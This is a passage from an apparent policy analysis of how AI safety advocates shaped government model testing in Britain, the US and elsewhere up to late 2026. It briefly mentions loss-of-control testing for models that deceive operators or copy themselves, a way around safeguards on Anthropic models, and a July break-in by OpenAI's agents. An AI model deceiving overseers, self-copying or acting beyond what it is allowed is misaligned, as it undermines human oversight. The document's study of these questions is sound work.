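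The British government also had an ordinary political motive. Donelan's department wanted Britain to become a global hub for safety research and to deepen its stake in an important technology. Britain could not outspend American companies on building models, so leading on safety was an attractive role for a prime minister who wanted influence. This motive could have produced a summit and an institute of some kind, but an institute that wrote standards would have satisfied it as well as one that tested models.

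In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Dario Amodei praised "government capacity to measure and monitor" AI models, almost exactly the phrase Whittlestone and Clark had used in their 2021 paper. Clark co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, so the match shows only that the company was still asking for the same thing. No similar evidence connects the paper to Sunak.

### The American order

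President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, three days before the British launch. Under Section 4, NIST had to develop guidelines for testing AI, and any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the government and report the results of its own safety tests. On 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department placed inside NIST. Sunak had announced his institute on 26 October, so one government may have borrowed the name from the other, or they may have agreed on it.

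How much of the order RAND wrote is disputed. In a hostile letter to Jason Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Ted Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4. Cruz added that the order contained all six proposals that Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, had made to a Senate panel on 19 September. That match is weaker evidence than it appears, because Alstott spoke less than six weeks before Biden signed the order, when the drafting was probably well advanced, and he may have been recommending in public what RAND had already suggested in private.

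Section 4 of the order is better evidence. Officials who took their ideas from NIST's face-recognition work or the Blueprint would have started from how people use a system, such as in hiring or policing. The order instead started from the amount of computing power used to train it, which is how early advocates had long thought about dangerous AI.

RAND's people did not get everything they wanted. In April 2023 Alstott had circulated a plan to require companies to get a licence to work on the most advanced AI, and said he had shown it to about 40 congressional staff from both parties. The order required reports but not licences, and Congress did not pass the plan.

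As with the chip controls, the people on both sides knew each other, which may help explain how RAND's drafts reached the right official. Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Matheny hired Ben Buchanan from CSET while Matheny was working in the Biden White House. Matheny then left to run RAND, and Buchanan was still advising the president on AI when RAND sent in its suggestions.

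The United States took longer than Britain to start testing. Nover reported in *Biden preaches AI safety* that the Commerce Department gathered a consortium of about 200 companies and other organisations in early 2024. That spring the American institute appointed Christiano as its head of AI safety, which a commentator in The Daily Beast took as a sign that the movement's power was spreading. In August the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for early access to their models, and in October Biden told it to work with the National Security Agency on classified tests. TIME put the American institute's budget at about a tenth of the British institute's.

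### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

In October 2023 Politico published the best-known account of the advocates' influence in Washington, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. The first group of fellows cost nearly $3 million.

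The three senators leading on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI companies; his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows would lead Congress to neglect bias and misinformation. Tim Stretton, who studies congressional oversight, saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

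Those named gave detailed replies. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said it had no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that it was misguided to think money motivated it. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no particular policy and did not select people for their belief in long-term risks. The senators' offices mostly said that fellows worked under senior staff. Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI, and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act.

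One of these replies is hard to reconcile with an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy described the fellowship as open to candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, however, Open Philanthropy asked for "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview. Horizon probably attracted people who already took these risks seriously, whether or not it screened for that.

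Retellings made stronger claims. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", although Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. The more serious weakness is that the account contains a lot about access and little about results. Congress passed no law requiring tests of frontier models in 2023 or 2024, and the executive branch created the American institute. Fellows in the agencies may have helped create it, but nobody has published evidence that a fellow caused a particular decision about testing.

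Some of the groups in the advocates' Washington network were founded in response to ChatGPT, which everyone else was reacting to as well. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several well-funded groups that had appeared only in the preceding months.

### What other governments did

Every large government saw ChatGPT in the same week. If the shock of its release and ordinary motives were enough to make governments set up testing teams, similar countries should have set up similar teams at about the same time.

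| Government | What it did by the end of 2024 | What it mainly looked for | Role of early advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Tested some models before release | Misuse, social harm, weak safeguards, loss of control | Large |
| United States | Required reports, then began testing | Similar, with more on national security | Large |
| Japan, Singapore, Canada | Set up institutes in 2024 | Mostly standards, guidance and research | Mainly through Britain's example |
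| European Union | Passed the AI Act | Unsafe products and violations of rights, with model risks added later | Some, during the negotiations |
| China | Required assessments from August 2023 | Forbidden content, discrimination, violations of rights | None evident |

No country had a comparable testing team by the end of 2024 except the two where advocates were closest to the centre of government. Japan, Singapore and Canada acted after Britain had shown them its plans at a summit. Germany felt the same shock and has a respected cybersecurity agency, but its government responded to the launch by saying it was taking notice with interest and looked forward to exploring cooperation. Australia opened its centre in 2026, after Leung travelled there to meet its leaders.

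This pattern supports the view that early advocates mattered, with two reservations. Britain and America also have unusually close ties to the leading AI companies, so their governments had more to test and better access to it. And the two cases are not independent, since Christiano advised one institute and joined the other, so they should carry somewhat less weight than two separate examples.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT and before Whittlestone and Clark's paper, and based it on EU product regulation. The first draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, and groups such as the Future of Life Institute were among those asking for them. The final law requires companies to evaluate their most capable models, but only since August 2025.

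China is the best evidence that a government can make testing compulsory for its own reasons. Its rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, eleven weeks before Britain launched an institute for voluntary testing. Any company offering the public a service that could shape opinion must complete a security assessment and register its model. The requirement grew out of a 2018 rule for online platforms, so officials already had a reason to require assessments and a procedure for them.

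A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample and refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The standard lists 31 risks. The first group concerns political content, such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and the rest include discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of personal rights. About 300 services had registered by the end of 2024.

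A powerful independent motive led China to test models earlier than Britain did, under stricter laws and much more widely. But the tests were designed to detect what Chinese officials already feared, so a model could pass them and still be able to plan a cyberattack without human help.

### When, by whom and for what

The advocates probably brought British testing for dangerous abilities forward by six months to two and a half years, and the best guess is about a year and a half. Without them, the taskforce would still have existed in 2023 and spent its money much as ministers had planned. Security officials might then have asked for tests of hacking and weapons knowledge during 2024, as models improved. They would probably have done so by spring 2026 at the latest, when Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials in Washington. The American estimate is similar but less certain, because NIST could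 have extended its existing work to chatbots at any time.

These figures depend heavily on whether the company heads who met Sunak count as early advocates. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had worried about advanced AI for years. If they had still held those worries and only the nonprofits and funders had been absent, Sunak might have heard much the same warning at the same meeting, and the speed-up could shrink to a few months.

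So far, the extra time has done more to give the British institute practice at testing models than to prevent harm. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reports that the institute had tested 16 models by November 2024. TIME reported that it had tested at least three frontier models before launch, and that one of these tests, on Google's Gemini Ultra, found no significant new risk. The institute kept many results private, so outsiders could not tell whether companies had changed anything in response.

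The case that early advocates mattered is stronger for staffing. Hogarth wrote for the AI Security Institute (2024) that the institute had more than 30 technical researchers by spring 2024. He had earlier said that the hardest part of the job was persuading leading researchers to join, since the government could not match company pay and had to offer a mission instead. That offer worked best on people who already thought the mission was urgent. Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he thought coordination was important and short of resources.

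Hogarth also thanked AI researchers in California who, without his knowledge, had been telling friends to join the taskforce and arguing for it with company leaders. This testimony is unusually good because it comes from an official. Without that network, Britain could still have hired academics such as the Oxford professors Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield, borrowed staff from GCHQ and paid contractors. Its team would probably have been smaller and needed another year or so to earn the companies' respect.

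How much credit the advocates deserve for the tests varies across the institute's four original priorities. Security agencies had their own reasons to study how AI could help criminals and terrorists, and how easily someone could break a model's safeguards. Researchers on discrimination and misinformation had been asking for tests of social harm since before ChatGPT. Rumman Chowdhury, who joined the taskforce in the same month as Leung, came from that tradition. A British institute without early advocates might well have covered these three priorities by 2026.

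The fourth priority was loss of control, which includes a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself. No British security agency, ministry or company had publicly asked the government to test for this before 2023, and the taskforce's partners for the work were advocates' organisations. Without the advocates, there is perhaps a one in ten chance that a public body anywhere would have been running such tests by the end of 2024.

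## What does the United States' return to model testing in 2026 show?

The US government that took office in January 2025 was openly hostile to AI safety advocates. Less than a year and a half later, it adopted part of what they had asked for. This episode comes closer than any other to testing whether officials would have wanted to examine AI models for their own reasons.

### What the new government kept

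Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that Trump revoked Biden's order on AI and three days later issued his own, which effectively ended the safety-testing requirements. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI in June, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

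But Lutnick did not close the institute, and companies were glad to see it continue. CIO Dive reported that a technology trade group welcomed the emphasis on voluntary testing, although proposed budget cuts and staff departures had already raised doubts about how much NIST, CAISI's parent agency, could do. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, a total that probably includes tests from the Biden administration. Some of the models were still unreleased, and developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do.

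CAISI was also useful to people who cared mainly about rivalry with China, because it published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its survival is fairly good evidence that testing had supporters outside the safety movement, but weaker evidence that they would have founded such a body, since keeping a small office open takes much less effort than creating one.

### The model that alarmed Washington

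In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations. The company said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives to discuss the model. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities and also first showed it to a select group.

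Officials took Anthropic's Mythos model seriously even though the administration was fighting the company in court. The administration was defending its decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. At the same time, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products, and the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120.

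By early May, administration officials were discussing formal reviews of new models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licences like those for new medicines. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### An order cancelled, then signed

The White House invited the heads of the leading companies to watch Trump sign an executive order on 21 May, then cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks had called Trump that morning, worried that voluntary reviews would lead to licensing. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump around that time, and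 quotes a source who dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China.

But Bessent reportedly belonged to a faction that wanted the order signed, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement had urged him to make testing compulsory. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

Section 3 of the order, printed in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the testing scheme. Agencies develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability, which the director of the NSA uses to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Those partners get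 the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. By its own terms, the section does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Draft of May 2026 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on companies | Report the results of their own safety tests | None | None |
| Which models | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Those above a classified threshold | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability |
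| Early government access | Not required | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Who sets the threshold | The White House, in public | The NSA leads | The NSA |

Because the draft leaked, outsiders can check what its opponents achieved. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the draft and the final order nearly identical. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, lists two notable differences. The government's early access to models fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the commerce secretary was added to the officials to be consulted. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with the shorter window and says that he and another official pushed for the clause against licensing. That clause was already in the May draft, so if he won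 it, he did so before his phone call. The call seems to have shortened the government's early access by 60 days and delayed the order by 12 days. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who used to be Vance's counsel, thought that Sacks had perhaps won a battle but "lost the war".

### The security agencies take over

The order put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge, and gave the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining CAISI in. On 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) defends CAISI on the grounds that it helps American companies and exposes weaknesses in Chinese models. Neither reason depends on fears of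 runaway AI. On 25 June, a House committee had advanced a bill that would put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

CAISI still continued to weaken. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, about three months after his appointment, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). By October it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would now answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November, said the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its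 offices. It called the center "tiny" and noted that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

The part of the government that early advocates had done most to create was weaker at the end of 2026 than at the start, while a more powerful part was responsible for testing AI models' hacking skills. This is roughly what we would expect if security agencies wanted this kind of testing for themselves. As a result, outsiders learn less from the tests, which the advocates had hoped would inform the public as well as the government.

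### A ban by evening letter

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government acted out of fear and without an agreed procedure. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department's export-control office directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around their safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality as they logged in, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips. They add that foreign-born people make up as much as 70% of technical staff at the leading companies, so a ban on foreigners would shut many engineers out of their own product.

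The department had reversed the ban on Fable 5 by the start of July, but Graylin and Rosenwasser say the administration also extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the episode chaotic and a possible preview of how the new oversight would work in practice.

The directive matters for judging the June order because a company that knows the government can halt its product overnight has good reason to join a voluntary review. Earlier that month, Dario Amodei had called for binding tests and a government power to block unsafe releases. The government then used export law to block his company's product before officials had finished the benchmark meant for identifying dangerous models.

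### A framework that nobody outside could read

The White House met its 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework but declined to publish it. The benchmarks and thresholds are secret. The framework itself is not classified, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft while the public had seen nothing (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Politico reported that it would exempt cheaper open models, which anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). In September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for the framework's release. Stan pointed out that open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview (2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

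On 10 September the framework was still secret, CBS News (2026) reported, and it remained so in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system in the legal publication Lawfare. The order explicitly disclaims licensing, but the label may be a fair description of how the scheme feels to a company after the events of 12 June. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, had already objected that the order relied on broad presidential discretion and avoided the ordinary rulemaking process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the narrower concern that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch its mistakes.

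On 29 September the White House issued another executive order, this time on "super intelligence", together with an industry accord. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised working with companies rather than regulating them. Days later Trump, whose administration had mocked talk of dangerous AI, created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

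### The argument that it was inevitable

The day after Trump signed the June order, the newsletter Transformer argued in *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* that he never really had a choice. According to the article, models were bound to become capable enough to threaten national security, and no government ignores such a threat for long, whatever it thinks of regulation. Opponents of regulation could hold their position only by denying that models would become that capable, and after Mythos they could no longer deny it. The article argues that they lost despite having a very sympathetic administration and a direct line to the president.

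This is a good argument, and the failed attempt to cancel the order strengthens it. Sacks and his allies stopped the order on the day of the ceremony, but Trump signed almost the same text twelve days later, so the pressure on him to sign had continued.

Transformer presents the order as proof that the advocates were right all along. That argument makes it harder to credit them with influence, because if capable models force governments to act, the advocates predicted the outcome correctly but may have had little to do with it.

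An Axios report from early May points the same way. It described a plan, separate from the executive order, for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use. One of its two sources said the plan was in the works before Mythos came out (Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*). If that is right, some officials in a hostile administration wanted tests even without a scare. But the claim rests on one anonymous person's recollection, and the plan covered models that governments themselves use. Any large customer checks what it buys, so the officials had not necessarily thought about testing models before they are released to anyone.

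CSIS analysts argue that the alarm over Mythos changed very little, because the five leading developers had already agreed to tests by CAISI and the order mostly extended that practice to more agencies. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that the administration would go further, since it had barely accepted even a purely voluntary scheme.

The two readings are more compatible than they seem. Mythos forced the government to act, and the easiest response was to extend what it already had. This doesn't show what the government would have done if there had been nothing to extend.

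### Not a world without advocates

Trump's officials disliked the early advocates, but the advocates had helped shape the situation those officials faced. The warning about Mythos came from a company whose leaders had worried about advanced AI for years and which chose to hold back a product it could have sold. A different company might have released the model and let customers or criminals discover what it could do. It might also have been cautious for commercial reasons, such as fear of lawsuits over break-ins, and OpenAI did limit its own model soon afterwards. But OpenAI was following a precedent by then, so its caution is weak evidence of what a different company would have done if it had built such a model first.

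CAISI also already had testers, working relationships with companies and a taskforce of experts from several agencies. NIST says the May agreements build on earlier partnerships that were renegotiated to suit the new administration. This is why CAISI could add three large companies within weeks of the Mythos announcement.

Earlier policy ideas had survived too. Axios noted that many of the proposals under discussion in May were already in the Biden order that Trump had revoked. The New York Times, in a passage that Platformer quotes, reported that a review might resemble the one Britain was developing. Both the order and the British review were partly the advocates' work. But the administration could have used another design if it had refused to borrow from Biden or Britain. Together with Dean Ball, who had advised Trump's White House on AI, Frazier had proposed a period for officials to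 "kick the tires" of new models.

The 2026 order therefore shows that a government can want testing without sympathising with the advocates, once testing exists and a frightening model has appeared. It cannot show that testing would have come without early advocates.

### What the government left out

The signed scheme differs from what advocates wanted in ways that reflect the interests of the agencies running it. It covers only hacking, though Transformer expected that biological risks would soon need a similar regime. The order's 30 days are meant to give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tools, so it does not provide for what should happen if a model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous. The NSA's decision determines who sees a model first, but a model with alarming skills can still go on sale a month later.

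The July break-in by OpenAI's agents could have widened the scope of testing, since it was close to the loss of control that early advocates had warned about. The White House finished the framework within weeks, but it measured hacking ability, as *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports. That may simply be because the June order had already fixed both the subject and the deadline. Still, testing how well a model can break into computers doesn't show whether it will do so without being asked.

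Washington had built tests for the danger it already feared, as Beijing did with forbidden content in 2023.

### Starting from nothing in April 2026

If there had been no CAISI, no company agreements, no Biden order to copy and no British institute when Mythos appeared, the NSA would still have employed some of the world's best hackers, and Bessent would still have worried about the banks.

| Task | What happened | Estimate if starting from nothing |
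|---|---|---|
| Examine one model's hacking skills | NSA was using Mythos by early May 2026 | About the same time |
| Sign testing agreements with leading developers | Two in August 2024, five by May 2026 | July to October 2026 |
| Finish a benchmark and a voluntary framework | August 2026 | October 2026 to April 2027 |
| Test for loss of control | Not part of the framework | Very unlikely before 2028 |

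The estimate for agreements is based on the American institute's first two, which took about nine months to sign. Officials in a hurry, facing companies that feared a ban, could probably have done it in three to six months. The framework would have taken longer than the actual four months because its writers would have been learning how to test a model at the same time. The best guess is December 2026, about four months late.

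Four months is a short delay, and on hacking this comparison favours the sceptics. Politics could have made the delay longer. Trump cancelled the order once even though it would have added little to what companies were already doing. Sacks would have had more to object to in a proposal for a new testing office, although the July break-ins would have given Bessent's side another chance.

A framework in December 2026 would have come more than two years after those first agreements, near the top of the range given earlier for how far advocates brought testing forward. A high estimate is expected here because this exercise assumes that no official would have started before Mythos, and the Axios source suggests that somebody had.

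If Anthropic had also given no warning, the government would have been in a worse position, though it is hard to say how much worse. OpenAI's similar model followed so closely that officials would probably have learned about the danger within weeks or a few months, possibly from an attack. They would most likely have started by ordering a company to shut off access while they worked out what to test, as the Commerce Department did on 12 June. The department did this even though the government had a testing body with two years of practice, which suggests that the head start did less to steady official decisions than the advocates had hoped.

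## What happened to gaps that no powerful institution had its own reason to fill?

Chip controls, lab security and tests of hacking skills all had powerful supporters who did not share the early advocates' worries. Either group could explain why these safeguards exist, so it is hard to measure what advocacy adds from these three cases. It helps to compare them with gaps that had only advocates or only powerful supporters.

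| | A powerful institution had its own motive | No powerful institution had a strong motive |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety advocates named the gap early | Chip controls, lab security, tests of hacking skills | AI welfare, ways to verify AI treaties |
| Other people took the lead | Deepfakes, children's safety | Discrimination by algorithms |

If institutions' own motives explain everything, gaps in the same column should have fared about equally well. If the advocates mattered, gaps in the top row should have got further, or got there sooner, than the ones below them. The bottom right cell should contain gaps that nobody named and nobody wanted to fill, but such gaps leave no record. Discrimination is an imperfect substitute for them because it had committed advocates of its own.

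### Deepfakes and discrimination

Sexual deepfakes, fake videos that put a real person's face on another body, began to spread online in late 2017. Virginia made sharing them a crime in 2019. Congress was much slower. House members introduced one deepfake bill in March 2024, according to the Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy*, and the first major federal law, the Take It Down Act, followed in May 2025. The act, which the House passed 409 to 2, makes it a crime to publish real or AI-made intimate images without consent. Similarly, California passed child-safety rules for companion chatbots in 2025, after parents sued chatbot companies over their children's deaths.

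Some groups worried about advanced AI, including the Future of Life Institute, campaigned against deepfakes, but only years after the first states had acted. So deepfakes give a rough idea of how fast American institutions move on an AI problem when they have their own reasons to act and little help from these advocates. The first state took under two years, and Congress took about seven and a half. Those delays are longer than most of the speed-ups estimated for chips and testing, even though deepfakes had visible victims and almost no defenders. The comparison is unfair in one way, since the president can restrict chip exports without Congress.

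Early advocates, mostly academics and civil rights groups, also campaigned against discrimination by algorithms, and the Biden White House was sympathetic. Colorado passed a law against such discrimination in 2024 and then postponed its start. Elon Musk's xAI later sued to overturn the law, and the Justice Department intervened in the case (Pillsbury, 2026). Advocates of any kind can apparently get a law passed in a friendly state without a powerful backer, but they may struggle to keep it.

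### AI welfare and treaties that nobody can check

AI welfare is the question of whether AI systems could have interests that deserve protection. It is only loosely a gap in AI safety, but many of the people and funders behind AI safety work took it up early. In 2017, Open Philanthropy published a long report on which beings might matter morally. Anthropic hired its first welfare researcher, Kyle Fish, in 2024, and in January 2026 it published a constitution for its Claude models in which it acknowledged deep uncertainty about their moral status.

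Almost nobody else has acted, and two US states, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, have passed laws against recognising AI systems as legal persons. Google's response to one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, is the best evidence of what a company would do without these advocates. In June 2022 he said publicly that a Google chatbot was sentient, and Google rejected the claim and fired him. Lifelike chatbots would eventually have prompted other people to raise the question, but without the early advocates there is perhaps a one in ten chance that a leading AI company would have employed anyone to study it by the end of 2026.

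Verification is a harder test, because governments might one day want it badly. Two countries that agree to limit the training of advanced AI need a way to catch each other cheating. In July 2023 the forum post *List of lists of government AI policy ideas* called international agreements particularly important and neglected, and acknowledged that good sources on them were scarce. The first source it listed was Mauricio Baker's study of nuclear arms control's lessons for AI treaties. Baker thought verification would be manageable if governments prepared by developing ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and setting up a partial inspection system early.

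Governments have little reason to pay for this preparation when no treaty is in prospect, and a treaty is hard to negotiate when nobody can verify compliance. Early work therefore matters more here than in areas where an institution will start on its own. In 2026 Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause in AI development. However, Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that American antitrust law might forbid companies from agreeing to one.

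Export enforcement may close part of the verification gap as a side effect. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would help the United States find smuggled chips, calls for ways to confirm a chip's location, which a treaty would also need. But a design that is good enough against smugglers may be too weak for a treaty. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill accepts "periodic" inspections, which give a cheat time to move the evidence, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on surprise. A treaty would also need to establish what the chips were computing, which export officials have much less reason to care about.

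### Twelve ideas from April 2023

A list written before the events is safer to use than cases picked today, which can be chosen to suit an argument. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who had co-written the 2019 appeal for security specialists, published such a list in April 2023. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) gives his personal guesses about policies that would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. He said that none of the ideas was original to him and that any of them might turn out to do harm.

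The table sorts his ideas by whether a powerful institution would have wanted each one even if nobody feared runaway AI. "Yes" means American public bodies have done most of what he asked. "Partly" means the measure is voluntary, covers only some states, or does only part of what he asked. "No" means there is at most a bill or a lapsed measure.

| Muehlhauser's idea | Independent motive | Position in late 2026 | Acted on? |
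|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Control exports of frontier models | Strong: rivalry with China | Tried for 18 days | No |
| 2. Require security features on chips | Strong: smuggling | Bill before Congress | No |
| 3. Track chips and license big clusters | Strong for tracking | Checks on sales and users abroad, no licences for clusters at home | Partly |
| 4. License frontier development | Weak | No licence needed | No |
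| 5. Set security requirements | Strong: theft by rivals | California requires companies to publish their practices | Partly |
| 6. Require testing and audits | Strong for hacking and weapons | Federal tests are voluntary | Partly |
| 7. Fund alignment and interpretability research | Weak | Small federal grants | Partly |
| 8. Fund defensive security research | Strong: cyberattacks | Defence research contest, plans for grants | Yes |
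| 9. Create an antitrust safe harbour | Strong: companies want to share warnings | Bill before Congress | No |
| 10. Require incident reports | Weak | State laws | Partly |
| 11. Clarify liability | Strong: injured people and their lawyers | Lawsuits and some state law | Partly |
| 12. Prepare emergency shutdown of clusters | Weak | Governor vetoed a Californian bill in 2024 | No |

Public bodies have acted at least partly on five of the eight ideas with a strong independent motive and two of the four without one. These rates, 63% and 50%, hardly differ. If the seven ideas acted on had been picked at random from the twelve, five or more would have come from the group with a strong motive 58% of the time.

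A few debatable scores could also change the result. If Congress includes the Chip Security Act in this year's defence bill, the strong group rises to six out of eight. If the disclosure laws in California and New York count as a way of tracking frontier developers, the fourth idea becomes a partial success and the weak group rises to three out of four. Some of the motives are debatable too. Regulators already collect reports of plane accidents and data breaches, so incident reporting might belong in the strong group.

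The choice of ideas probably narrows the difference further. Muehlhauser wrote that some of his ideas were easier to achieve politically than others. He left out international agreements because he had not seen one that seemed both feasible and effective, so the list lacks the hardest gap without a powerful backer. He also left out controls on chip exports, which the government had already imposed. Since advocates had named all twelve ideas, the list can test whether an independent motive helps, but it can't show how similar ideas would have fared without advocates.

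### Opponents have motives too

In all three failures in the strong group, another powerful institution objected. Stopping chip smugglers is popular. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* supports the Chip Security Act on national-security grounds, and so does the advocates' own Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which argues that location checks would let American companies export more chips. A House committee approved the bill by voice vote in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the computer maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the vote to the charges.

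But the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes an earlier version of the bill that told officials to study stronger features, such as limits on what a chip can do, and would have let them make these compulsory within two years. That version gave companies 180 days to start verifying locations. By March the deadline had grown to as much as a year, which Rehman attributes to industry pressure. Even so, the idea has advanced considerably since Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) reprinted Muehlhauser's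 list, when one critic thought security features on chips would amount to a surveillance society for computers.

Muehlhauser's antitrust idea, which would let companies cooperate on safety without breaking competition law, shows the same thing. Companies had wanted similar protection for sharing warnings about cyberattacks, and Congress gave it to them in 2015, long before most people had heard of AI safety. By 2026 AI companies had another ordinary reason to want protection, because Chinese developers were copying their models by distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors developed an earlier version of the proposal, reports that antitrust concerns had kept members of the industry's Frontier Model Forum from even discussing how to counter distillation. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) also asked for safe harbours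 for AI safety and security.

In July two senators and two representatives, one from each party in each house, introduced a bill to protect cooperation against distillation and weapons. The bill would also protect cooperation against the loss of human control, so an ordinary motive might put one of the advocates' main concerns into law. It would even let companies agree to delay a model if they told the Justice Department first, which is the provision antitrust officials dislike most. In October the Trump administration described the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included debate over whether companies needed an exemption at all.

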